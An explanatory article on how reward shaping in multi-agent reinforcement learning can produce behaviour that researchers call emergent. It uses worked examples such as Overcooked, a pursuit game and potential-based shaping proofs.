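# Reward shaping as a hidden source of emergent behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments

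## Rewards, shaping and the claim that a behaviour emerged

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several computer programs learn by trial and error in a shared world, usually a simulated one. Researchers use it to train game players and teams of robots. They also use it for experiments in which they put learning programs into a small world with food, tools or opponents, let them train, and report the strategies that appear. Some of these strategies look social, such as trading or building shelters. Experimenters usually call such behaviour emergent, meaning that nobody programmed it or asked for it. But the programs learn from a numerical reward function that people write, and this function often includes rewards for things other than the task itself. A strategy may result from the task or from these additional rewards, and researchers can't tell which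 from a video of the trained programs.

### One learner

An agent, in this field, is a program that observes a world, chooses actions and learns to collect reward. Time runs in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, the world moves to its next state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, usually a neural network. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of the rewards in it is the return. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, so that the return becomes

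r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 3.5 to the return. After the agent acts, training adjusts its policy to make actions that led to a higher return more likely.

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates this with a Mars rover that has to get back to its base. A steep slope leads there directly, with an even chance of arriving (+10) or crashing (−10). A longer route gives a reward of −1 at each of two stops and carries a risk of roughly 0.3 of getting stuck (−3). The slope is worth 0 on average and the detour between 4 and 5, so the best policy takes the detour. If there were no penalty for crashing, the slope would be worth 5 on average, and the best policy would drive straight down it. The rover's caution therefore depends on the crash penalty, which is a number in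 the reward function even though it looks like a fact about Mars.

### Several learners

With several agents the loop is the same, except that the next state and every agent's reward can depend on what all of them do. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward, so their interests coincide. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's +1 is the other side's −1, so their interests are opposed. Most simulated societies are general-sum games that lie somewhere between, with mixed interests. A small change to the rewards can move an environment from one class to another. For example, Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging game in which agents gather items, some of which they can only collect together. If every agent receives +1 whenever anyone collects an item, they share one interest. If only the agents that did the collecting receive a reward, each has a reason to get there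 before the others but still needs them for the items it can't collect alone.

Unlike the rover, an agent among other agents has no best policy, only a best response to whatever the others are doing. In the textbook's Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. The first number in each cell is the reward of the hunter who picks the row.

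| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, a hunter gets 4 for joining in and 3 for taking a hare. If the other goes for a hare, a hunter gets nothing for the stag and 2 for a hare. "Both stag" and "both hare" are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning sets of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. The game has a third equilibrium, in which both hunters randomise. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two agents does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although it gives each agent −3 and mutual cooperation would give each −1.

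The definition also does not determine which equilibrium a pair of learners will reach. Early in training, agents act almost at random. Against a partner that picks each option half the time, hunting the stag earns 2 on average and hunting the hare earns 2.5. Both learners therefore shift towards hares, and each shift lowers the other's expected reward from the stag. Albrecht and colleagues point out that simple learning algorithms can settle on the safer outcome in this way and miss the better one. Each agent's environment keeps changing because the others are learning, so a small early change to the rewards can have a disproportionate effect on the outcome.

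### Why designers add rewards

The task reward is given for the outcome the experiment is about, such as winning, hiding, eating or delivering a meal. It is often sparse, meaning that it comes rarely or late. An untrained agent then has nothing to learn from, because a reward can only strengthen behaviour that has already occurred. Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the problem to teaching a pigeon to bowl: a trainer who gives no reward until the bird produces something like a proper throw will wait a very long time. An agent choosing at random among six actions has a 1 in 6¹⁰ chance, or about one in sixty million, of producing a particular sequence of ten. If success also requires a partner to carry out ten steps of its own, the two probabilities multiply.

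The usual remedy is to reward intermediate steps. Where R is the task reward, the agents train on

R′ = R + F

and F is the shaping term. It pays to take this notion broadly, so that it covers any reward or penalty beyond the task reward. One designer adds a bonus to speed up learning, another a penalty to keep agents inside the arena, a third a cost of hunger because the simulated world has hunger in it. The learning algorithm makes no distinction between these motives. All it receives is the sum.

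*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) shows how much agents' behaviour can depend on shaping. Pairs of agents were trained in Overcooked, a cooking game in which only delivering a soup with three onions earns the task reward of 20. With the task reward alone, the agents scored 0.0 in both kitchen layouts, in all five training runs of each. With hand-made bonuses for putting ingredients in the pot, fetching dishes and picking up cooked soup, they reached average task returns of 65.6 and 194.8, or roughly three and ten soups an episode. The zeros hold for one learning algorithm and a budget of 409,600 steps per run. A longer run might have produced a delivery, but within that budget the agents delivered soup only with shaping. In a third task, a version of the foraging game, the task reward was enough. Agents reached 0.704 of the maximum without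 shaping and 0.664 with it, a difference well within the variation between runs, though the shaped agents learned faster.

Designers have other ways to deal with sparse rewards. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) describes agents that receive a single goal and, early in training, explore in a directed way. This method still involves a kind of reward. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies a related single-agent method and reinterprets its training objective as an implicit reward for reaching states that resemble the goal.

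Shaping can change the problem as well as make it easier. Abboud and Gal (2026) warn in *ARMS* that with several agents, an added reward may alter the set of Nash equilibria, so the agents end up with a good solution to a different game. Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but designers mostly use plain bonuses for events, which, as Urgun and Gungor note, carry no such guarantee.

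### What "emergent" claims

In these experiments, calling a behaviour "emergent" is a claim about what caused it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of hiders and seekers that learned to build shelters and climb ramps. They attributed these strategies solely to competition between the teams, although the reward also included a penalty for straying too far from the play area. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) uses the word in the same way, reporting "emergent role specialization" among seven agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone keeps the river clean. The agents had no role labels, but three collected about 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and collected none, and one hardly moved.

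Other definitions of emergence are stricter or different. *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) cites a philosophical definition under which an emergent property cannot be predicted from, or reduced to, the simpler parts of a system. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies the term to what a collective does and none of its members does alone, and treats the tool use of single agents separately. Neither definition is much use for examining a reward function. A plainer working definition is behaviour that the reward function neither specifies nor directly rewards, and that appears through learning. Anyone can check the first condition by reading the code.

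On this definition, a behaviour can be emergent and still depend on a shaping term. Johanson and colleagues gave agents no reward for trading in their fruit-trading world, yet found that the choice of other rewards can help or hinder trade. Experimenters also see emergence and shaping as compatible. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated football, calls coordination emergent in its title and uses a weighted sum of shaping rewards in its method.

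The distinction matters because readers take the behaviour as evidence of what a task, or competition itself, brings out in learning agents, and they expect to see it again in other worlds with the same task. Later accounts of an experiment tend to omit the additions to the reward. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) summarises the fruit-trading experiment as one in which agents trade because they prefer the fruit they are worse at producing, but leaves out the penalties for hunger and movement. A reader would conclude that complementary tastes and skills are enough for a market to form, which may be true but would take an experiment to establish.

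### Two things a shaping term can do

Suppose an employer pays its staff three pounds for every day they cycle to work. Anna tries it, finds that cycling takes twenty minutes instead of forty by bus, and would keep cycling if the payments stopped. Ben hates the ride and cycles because of the payments. Someone who saw only their bicycles in the shed could not tell which of them was doing it for the money.

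The payment has an incentive effect on Ben because it makes a behaviour worthwhile that otherwise would not be. It has a discovery effect on Anna because it led her to a behaviour that would be worthwhile without it, but that she had never tried. Cancelling the scheme would distinguish the two effects, but a comparison with a firm that never had a scheme would not, since Anna and Ben would both take the bus there. Similarly, if an experimenter removes a shaping term and trains new agents from scratch, the behaviour may vanish whether the term had an incentive effect or a discovery effect.

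The Overcooked experiment contains both effects. A three-onion soup earns 20 with or without bonuses, so shaping had a discovery effect where it led agents to deliver such soups. But the game's built-in shaping also gives 5 for picking up any cooked soup, including one that nobody ordered. When Urgun and Gungor trained agents with the built-in shaping in the layout where the chefs must pass ingredients across a counter, the agents delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes. All 407 were worthless, and 386 contained a single onion. This is an incentive effect, because the bonus gave agents a reason to cook these soups that the task reward alone would not. It is easy to spot because the behaviour is silly. An incentive effect that produced sensible-looking behaviour, such as trade, would attract much less suspicion.

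With several agents, whether a behaviour increases one agent's reward depends on what the others do. A workable test is to remove the shaping term from the reward after training and check whether any agent would gain by dropping the behaviour while the others carry on as before. If so, the term was sustaining the behaviour, which is therefore evidence about the task and the term together. If no agent would gain, the behaviour is stable under the task reward alone. The experimenter can then claim that it is stable, but not that agents would learn it without the shaping term.

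Anyone running or judging such an experiment can start by listing every term that acts as a reward, including those that look like part of the environment, and working out on paper what each term can change. They can then remove the terms that might explain the behaviour, one at a time, retraining the agents after each removal, and vary the size and timing of those that turn out to matter. They should measure the behaviour itself, over enough independent runs to distinguish an effect from chance. The last step is to judge both the behaviour and the wording of the claim, including whether to attribute the behaviour to the task alone or to the task and a penalty of −10.

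## Listing everything in an experiment that acts as a reward

Papers often describe their reward functions incompletely. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct the training problem in ten papers on cars that learn to drive. Only one paper fully described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. For the other nine, they had to write to the authors. A complete list of rewards therefore requires checking the configuration files and the code as well as the paper.

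The paper is still the place to start, because it gives the purpose of each term, and its appendix usually has more of the numbers than its main text. The configuration of the actual run comes next. Many environments let users switch rewards on and off, so "the standard reward" means whatever the defaults were in the version the experimenters installed. The code is easiest to trace backwards, from the line where the learning algorithm receives its reward, through every function that changes that number, to the simulator. In Overcooked, for example, the simulator produces the rewards, but a wrapper (a layer of code between simulator and learner) determines how much each chef receives. The game's own training wrapper gives each chef the full team reward, whereas Urgun and Gungor split it equally.

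A short run that logs each reward term separately will show whether the list is missing anything, because the terms should add up to the total reward the learner received. Urgun and Gungor's log includes an entry for the amount the code cut off when a reward was too large.

### Events, damage and failed actions

Event bonuses are the easiest terms to find. In Overcooked, a chef earns 3 for putting an ingredient in the pot, 3 for fetching a dish at a useful moment and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Seeing which actions a bonus favours is harder. Urgun and Gungor replayed recorded moments of the game twice, once with a chef using the object in front of it and once with the chef standing still, and compared the rewards. The comparison showed that picking up a worthless soup earned a bonus, and that starting to cook an incomplete recipe earned exactly as much as standing still. This test needs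 no training and works in any simulator that can restore a saved state, but it measures rewards only one step ahead. When Urgun and Gungor penalised both mistakes and changed nothing else, the chefs stopped delivering worthless soups but delivered no good ones either.

Damage-based rewards are common in combat games. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a team of agents fights script-controlled units. The aim is to win, but by default agents also receive reward for the damage they do and for each kill. Users can change these values or switch to a reward of only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the damage reward, along with 10 for a kill and 200 for a win.

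Doing damage usually helps a team win, but not always. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shields in this game recover after a period without fighting. If damage to shields is rewarded, a team could in principle earn more by letting an enemy's shields recover and then attacking it again. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the win bonus and on the time limit, so the damage reward, the win bonus and the time limit belong on the list together.

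A full list is needed even when a paper labels its reward "dense" or "sparse", because different papers use these labels for different rewards in the same game. In *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the dense reward includes −1 whenever an agent's own health falls. In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), only agents that survive the battle receive the win bonus. In both cases, units that hung back from the fighting might look cautious, but a reward term could explain their behaviour. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) gives reward only for eliminating all enemies and calls this "fully sparse", to distinguish it from earlier "sparse" versions that also gave reward when a single enemy or ally died.

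Penalties for failed actions are easy to mistake for part of the environment's physics. In a task from *A Cordial Sync* (2020), two agents carry a television through a living room to its stand, and their actions fail if they are incompatible with each other. *GRIDTOPIX* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2021) lists the task's rewards: +1 for success, −0.01 for each step, −0.02 for a failed action and −0.1 for a failure to coordinate, plus a reward for getting closer to the stand. The paper compares "shaped" with "terminal" rewards, but the terminal version removes only the reward for getting closer. All three penalties remain because the paper defines terminal rewards in a way that allows terms that don't depend on the goal.

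Unsuccessful episodes lasted about 250 steps, so the step penalty alone came to about −2.5, against +1 for success. When Jain and colleagues also removed the −0.02 penalty for failed actions, the success rate of agents trained by their method rose from 24.6% to 44.5%. A reader who took "terminal" to mean that the agents learned from success alone would miss these penalties and their effect.

### Who receives a reward, and in what form

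Urgun and Gungor's hand-made bonuses worked in the Overcooked layout with the dividing counter only because both chefs shared each one equally. When a bonus went only to the chef that performed the action, the average task return fell from 65.6 to 0.4. One chef can reach the ingredients and the other can reach the pot, so the chef supplying the ingredients received nothing for it. In a similar test with a different set of bonuses, useful ingredients reaching the pot fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, although the team's total reward for each event was the same. The list therefore needs to state which agents receive each reward term, unless the learning algorithm trains all agents on one team total, in which case the split makes no difference.

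When agents that share a reward cooperate, this shows that they can coordinate, but not that agents with separate interests would help each other.

Code between the environment and the learner often changes the rewards again. For example, *Decision-making with Speculative Opponent Models* (2022) scales the StarCraft rewards so that the highest possible total is about 20. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. Clipping, which replaces any value beyond a bound with the bound itself, can change the ranking because a bound of 1, for instance, makes rewards of 10 and 1 equal. Subtracting an average from every reward can also change it, since long episodes then lose more than short ones.

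Designers can also create incentives outside the reward by adding terms to the loss, which is the quantity a learning algorithm adjusts a policy to minimise. *A Cordial Sync* adds a term that makes compatible pairs of actions more likely, and with this term the success rate in moving the television rose from 48.8% to 58.7%. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) adds biases that encourage agents to send informative messages and respond to them, because agents had struggled to learn to communicate without such help. When an experiment reports that agents began to communicate, a term like this matters as much as any reward bonus.

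### Why ending an episode works as a reward

An agent receives nothing after an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of zero for every step that would have followed. Ending the episode therefore acts as a punishment if the rewards from those steps would have been positive overall, and as a reward if they would have been negative.

Designers sometimes deliberately use the end of an episode as a reward or penalty. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate example motions, ends the episode when a character's head or torso touches the ground, and describes this as another way of shaping the reward. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses only negative rewards in a landing task so that agents don't prolong the episode. Using only negative rewards is reasonable when episodes usually end because the agent has succeeded.

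Negative rewards work less well where an episode can also end in failure. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared rewards of different signs for agents learning from demonstrations. Agents given only positive rewards failed the task in every environment and always stayed until the time limit. Agents given only negative rewards did better where completing the task was the only way to end an episode early. Where episodes could end early in other ways, these agents had short episodes but succeeded less often than agents with unbiased rewards.

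A pursuit game shows how the numbers interact. Catching the prey earns 10, each step costs 0.1, and crashing into a wall costs 1 and ends the episode. The episode stops after 200 steps in any case, and a successful chase takes 50. Without discounting, and ignoring the cost of the single step that a crash takes, the returns are:

| What the pursuer does | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Catches the prey after 50 steps | 10 − 50 × 0.1 | 5 |
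| Chases for 200 steps and fails | −200 × 0.1 | −20 |
| Crashes at once | −1 | −1 |

If a chase succeeds with probability p, its expected return is

5p − 20(1 − p) = 25p − 20

This is more than −1 only if p is greater than 19/25, or 0.76. A pursuer that catches its prey three times out of four would therefore do better to drive into the wall at the start. This is easy to miss because the reward for a catch is ten times as large as the penalty for a crash.

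An untrained pursuer catches almost nothing, so crashing is far better for it than chasing, and once it has learned to crash it stops practising the chase. If the prey is learning too, p can fall back below 0.76 late in training, and even skilled pursuers may start to crash again. An observer might report that they had learned to give up against a superior opponent, but the actual cause would be the step cost of 0.1 and the rule about walls.

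Each of the other settings moves the threshold:

- With a time limit of 100 steps, a failed chase costs only 10 and the threshold drops to 0.6.
- With a discount factor of 0.99 it is about 0.7.
- If a crash doesn't end the episode, crashing never pays.
- If the code clips every reward to between −1 and 1, a catch is worth 1 and a successful chase about −4, so even a pursuer that never misses does better to crash.

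With several pursuers it also matters whether a crash removes one of them or ends the episode for all.

An agent can learn to quit early even when there is no step cost to escape. Jain and colleagues trained an agent to navigate to a point using a terminal reward and no step cost, and it learned to stop at once. Stopping and wandering without reaching the goal both earned zero, so the agent had simply failed to learn the task. A reader can distinguish this case from the pursuer's only by looking at the list of rewards.

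The way code handles a time limit can also cause problems, because learning algorithms estimate a state's value partly from what they expect to follow it. If the code treats running out of time as a real ending, it sets the value of everything after that point to zero. If it treats running out of time as an interruption, it uses the estimated value of the next state. One of the driving projects that Knox and colleagues examined instead discarded any drive that reached the 120-second limit, which made its estimates somewhat too optimistic.

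Phases without reward also shape behaviour. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek, neither team receives reward during an opening phase in which the seekers can't move. The hiders' actions in this phase don't directly affect their reward, so they are useful only if they help later. This favours preparation, such as building. A reward-free phase is easy to leave off a list of rewards because it has no number attached.

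### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues also devised eight checks for a finished reward function. Failing any of the first five means something is wrong, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| | Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe shaping | A term rewards a way of doing the task, not its outcome, and nothing guarantees that this is harmless |
| 2 | Order of preference | People agree that one course of events is better, but it earns less |
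| 3 | Risk | A gamble pays at odds that people would refuse |
| 4 | Loopholes | Trained agents do something unwanted that raises their return |
| 5 | Missing outcomes | Something that matters has no term |
| 6 | Redundancy | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| 7 | Trial and error | The designers adjusted the reward until the agents performed well |
| 8 | Incomplete description | The paper omits reward terms, endings, the discount factor or the length of a step |

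They applied these checks to 19 papers on driving, including the ten they had studied in detail. At least 13 of the papers used shaping. The second check compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave more reward to the car that crashed. One of these rewarded the car for its speed at every step and subtracted only 10 for a collision, so the drive that ended in a crash earned about 601, while staying parked earned −50.

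The third check is the pursuit calculation in general form. Take a safe option B and a gamble that ends in either a good outcome C or a bad outcome A, write G for the return, and solve

G(B) = pG(C) + (1 − p)G(A)

for p, the chance of success at which the two are equally good. In the pursuit game, B is the immediate crash. In the driving papers, B is staying parked, and p converts into kilometres driven per collision. None of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than a drunk teenager before driving became worthwhile, although one of them was for a racing game. The exact figures depend on assumptions about speed and distance, but the gap is so wide that better assumptions would hardly close it.

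The fourth check adapts well to emergent behaviour. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded episode, changing it just enough to remove the suspicious behaviour, and comparing the two returns. An experimenter can do the same with trade or shelter-building, and calculate the difference for each reward term. If the episode with trade has a higher return only because of one penalty, that penalty is the first term to investigate. With several agents, the experimenter also has to specify what the other agents do in the altered episode, which was not necessary for Knox and colleagues' single car.

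The checks take judgement and much manual work. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method, and described checking by hand for every kind of unwanted behaviour as impractical in a domain as complex as driving. Researchers have since automated parts of the work, with Urgun and Gungor's replay test and the measure in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) as two examples. The 2025 measure compares a person's preferences between sets of episodes with the reward function's ranking of them, so it depends on the quality of those preferences.

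### Where the numbers come from

Designers seldom have a principled basis for the size of a reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners about their most recent reward function, and 92% had used trial and error. To study the effects of this practice, they used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, where a single agent should avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Each reward function in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

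They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One function kept agents fed for between 5,000 and 20,000 steps of training with a discount factor of 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. A reward function may therefore work well only with the settings its designer happened to use.

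Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. The available algorithms could learn from the plain task reward, but 97% of the participants added shaping. For 53%, the best policy under the reward they submitted was not the best policy for the task in at least some arrangements of the grid. One participant's reward made it optimal to stand at the water and drink forever. The main cause was that most participants (83%) set reward values by judging how good each state was, whereas an agent adds up rewards over time. A mildly good state that lasts can therefore earn more than an excellent one that is hard to reach. The participants were mostly students and the environment was a toy one, so the percentages may not carry over to professional work. The mistake itself does carry over, and it also occurs in the pursuit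 game, whose designer compared a catch with a crash but forgot to count the steps.

Of the 22 participants for whom the comparison made sense, 15 had tried and dropped a reward function that did much better than the one they submitted when used with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues warn that this can make it misleading to test a component of the learning algorithm by removing it and retraining. If the designer tuned the reward with that component in place, performance may drop without it even if the component was useless. The same could happen when a reward term is removed, if the sizes of the other terms were suited to having it there.

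Tuning rewards by trial and error is an even bigger problem for claims about emergence. A designer who keeps adjusting the rewards until the agents trade has selected for trade, even if none of the reward terms refers to trade. The final reward function doesn't show this selection, so the list should also record how the designers chose each value, which versions they dropped, and what they hoped to see.

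### Which terms belong to the task

Researchers disagree about which of these terms are a problem. Brendon Boldt, Yonatan Bisk and David Mortensen, who study the languages that agents develop, distinguish the reward motivated by the task itself from rewards that designers add to make learning easier. They think the added rewards conflict with the idea of emergence, because emergent behaviour should arise from a system's basic properties, and designers add these rewards to influence the result.

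Others think incentives are what these experiments should study. *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (2020) reports that agents developed a communication protocol without the specialised biases of earlier experiments, because the environment gave them the right incentives. On this view, an experimenter who wants to know what makes agents communicate or trade should study them in a world full of needs and dangers. Hunger in Johanson and colleagues' fruit-trading world then counts as part of the environment, just as the fruit does.

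Both positions have a weakness. Every reward is designed, since somebody also chose the task reward, the time limit and what happens after a crash. Even a careful reader can't always tell whether a term counts as shaping. Knox and colleagues concluded that whether a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane was shaping depended on where the car was, because some US states require drivers to keep right. On the other hand, if every incentive counts as part of the world, a designer can excuse any bonus by giving it a natural-sounding name, such as "the pleasure of trading" for a reward paid on each exchange of goods.

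One way to sort the terms is by whether the designer would keep them if agents learned just as well without them. The designer would drop the Overcooked bonus for fetching a dish, which exists only to help learning, but would keep hunger because it is part of the world they want. We learn from this what the experiment is about, but not what caused the behaviour, so both kinds of term belong on the list and are candidates for removal later.

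### The list itself

The list should record each term's size, recipient and purpose, and how often it applies per episode, both early and late in training. Multiplying size by frequency gives the term's contribution to the return. Early in training, when the pursuer always runs out of time, the step cost of 0.1 contributes −20 per episode, which makes it the largest term in the game. It contributes −5 once the pursuer catches its prey every time.

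A reward term that hardly ever fires late in training may still matter. Trained agents may avoid crashes because crashes are penalised, in which case the logged penalty will be zero. Counting how often each term fires can therefore help find the terms that dominate the return, but it can't show that a rarely fired term has no effect.

The first four rows below describe the pursuit game, for a pursuer that at first runs out of time and eventually always catches its prey in 50 steps. The remaining rows are for kinds of term that are easy to overlook, and the reader can fill them in.

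| Term | Size | Who receives it | Times per episode, early | Times per episode, late | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | +10 | Pursuer | 0 | 1 | The task |
| Step cost | −0.1 | Pursuer | 200 | 50 | Shorter chases |
| Crash | −1, ends the episode | Pursuer | 0 | 0 | Keeping off the walls |
| Time limit | No reward after step 200 | Everyone | 1 | 0 | Shorter training runs |
| Failed or invalid action | | | | | |
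| Phase without reward | | | | | |
| Sharing within a team | | | | | |
| Clipping or rescaling | | | | | |
| Extra term in the loss | | | | | |

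## Working out on paper whether a term changes the equilibria

An experimenter with a complete list of reward terms can rule some of them out as incentives before training anything. A few lines of algebra show that shaping terms of a particular form can't make a behaviour worthwhile for an agent if it wasn't already. Such a term may still have a discovery effect by helping agents find the behaviour.

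### Shaping that cancels out

The form has to prevent an agent from gaining reward by going in circles. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a road with four stops before the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can collect more reward by repeating this than by reaching the goal.

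The remedy is to penalise steps back. Klassen gives the stops scores of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adds the change in score to the agent's reward. A step forward still earns the extra 3, but a step back now loses 3, so a trip forward and back has a net reward of −2, the same as before the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general rule. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and for each step pays the agent

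F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The factor γ is there because the learner discounts whatever comes one step later. In an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted shaping adds up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), and the next one takes it away again. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term, so after n steps only the two ends of the sum remain:

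γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) tends to 0 and the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies and the gaps between them stay the same. This holds even when transitions are random, because the intermediate terms cancel in every episode.

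Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added term not of this form changes the best policy in at least one world. It may not do so in the world being studied.

### Why the equilibria stay the same

Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended the result to several agents in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. They fix the policies of all agents but one, so the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Potential-based shaping shifts the return of each of that agent's policies by the same −Φ(s₀), so its best responses to the others do not change. The shaped game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the original.

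As an example, the table gives the row hunter's reward in the Stag Hunt for hunting the stag and for hunting a hare. One version has a potential of 2 at the start, and another has a bonus of 1.1 for hunting hares.

| Row hunter's reward | Partner hunts stag: stag / hare | Partner hunts hare: stag / hare |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 4 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| With the potential | 2 / 1 | −2 / 0 |
| With the hare bonus | 4 / 4.1 | 0 / 3.1 |

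With the potential, hunting stag is still better by 1 if the partner hunts stag, and hunting hare is still better by 2 if the partner doesn't. With the bonus, hunting hare is better either way, so "both stag" is no longer an equilibrium.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved the same theorem and allowed each agent its own potential. A designer can therefore shape a hider by its distance from cover and a seeker by its distance from the hider, or shape only one agent. Lu and colleagues also proved the converse for games. Devlin and Kudenko expect the equilibria to stay the same when agents see only part of the world and the potential depends on what they observe.

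### When the potential is not zero at the end

Most experiments run in episodes that end, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) doesn't vanish. It depends on where and when the episode stops, which the agents can influence. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. The first earns a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. An agent that starts one step away from both, in a state with a potential of 0, gets a shaped return of 100 + 10γ from the first and 1,000γ from the second. It therefore prefers the second for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 109.9 and 990.

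The same leftover can create an equilibrium. Grześ uses a game in which two agents share every reward. One agent first chooses between a safe route and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions, and the pair does well if the actions match and badly if they don't. Suppose the designer gives the mismatch state a potential of 25, gives every other state 0, and doesn't discount rewards.

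| Outcome | Task return | Return with the potential left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 9 | 9 |
| Risky route, actions match | 10 | 10 |
| Risky route, actions don't match | −10 | 15 |

On the task reward, an agent would always gain by leaving a mismatch. With the shaping, neither agent gains by leaving it, so it becomes an equilibrium. The original equilibria also disappear, because whichever action one agent picks, the other now does better on the risky route by picking the opposite.

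An ordinary step cost causes the same problem. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 0.1 per step is potential-based shaping with a potential of 10 in every state, since 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1. If episodes never ended, it would not change the equilibria. But if an episode ends after n steps, a term of 10γⁿ remains in the return. The step cost is therefore equivalent to a reward of 10 for ending the episode in any way, discounted by the time it takes. The pursuit game pays the same 10 for a catch, which is why crashing into a wall was attractive.

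Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode stops, including a state where a time limit cuts it off. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts the potential that the agent has built up, which looks odd in a log. For example, an agent at a potential of 9 just before the goal gets a shaping reward of −9 when it reaches the goal. If this deduction is left out, the agent keeps the potential of the state before the last one, so the same problem occurs one step earlier.

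If the code treats running out of time as an interruption, the learner's estimate of the next state's value is already lower by Φ(sₙ). This cancels the leftover shaping term, so the potential should be kept when time runs out.

Two other mistakes stop the terms from cancelling. One is to use a different discount factor from the learner's. Designers often reward an agent for the reduction in its distance to a goal, without γ, which adds (1 − γ)Φ(next state) to every step. If the potential is minus the distance and γ is 0.99, an agent that stays 20 squares away loses an extra 0.2 per step. The other mistake is to clip the shaped reward, which can reduce a large deduction at the end but leave the small gains along the way untouched.

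### A test for any term

Along any n-step path, the discounted sum of a potential-based shaping term is γⁿΦ(last) − Φ(first), which depends only on the path's length and its first and last states. You can therefore show that a term is not potential-based by finding two paths of the same length between the same two states whose discounted sums differ.

Suppose a racing game gives a car a bonus of 3 each time it enters a checkpoint, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A car that starts just outside the checkpoint can drive in, out, in and out again, or it can stand still for four steps, and it ends where it began in both cases. Driving earns a discounted bonus of 3 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.43 and standing still earns 0, so the bonus fails the test for leaving the equilibria unchanged.

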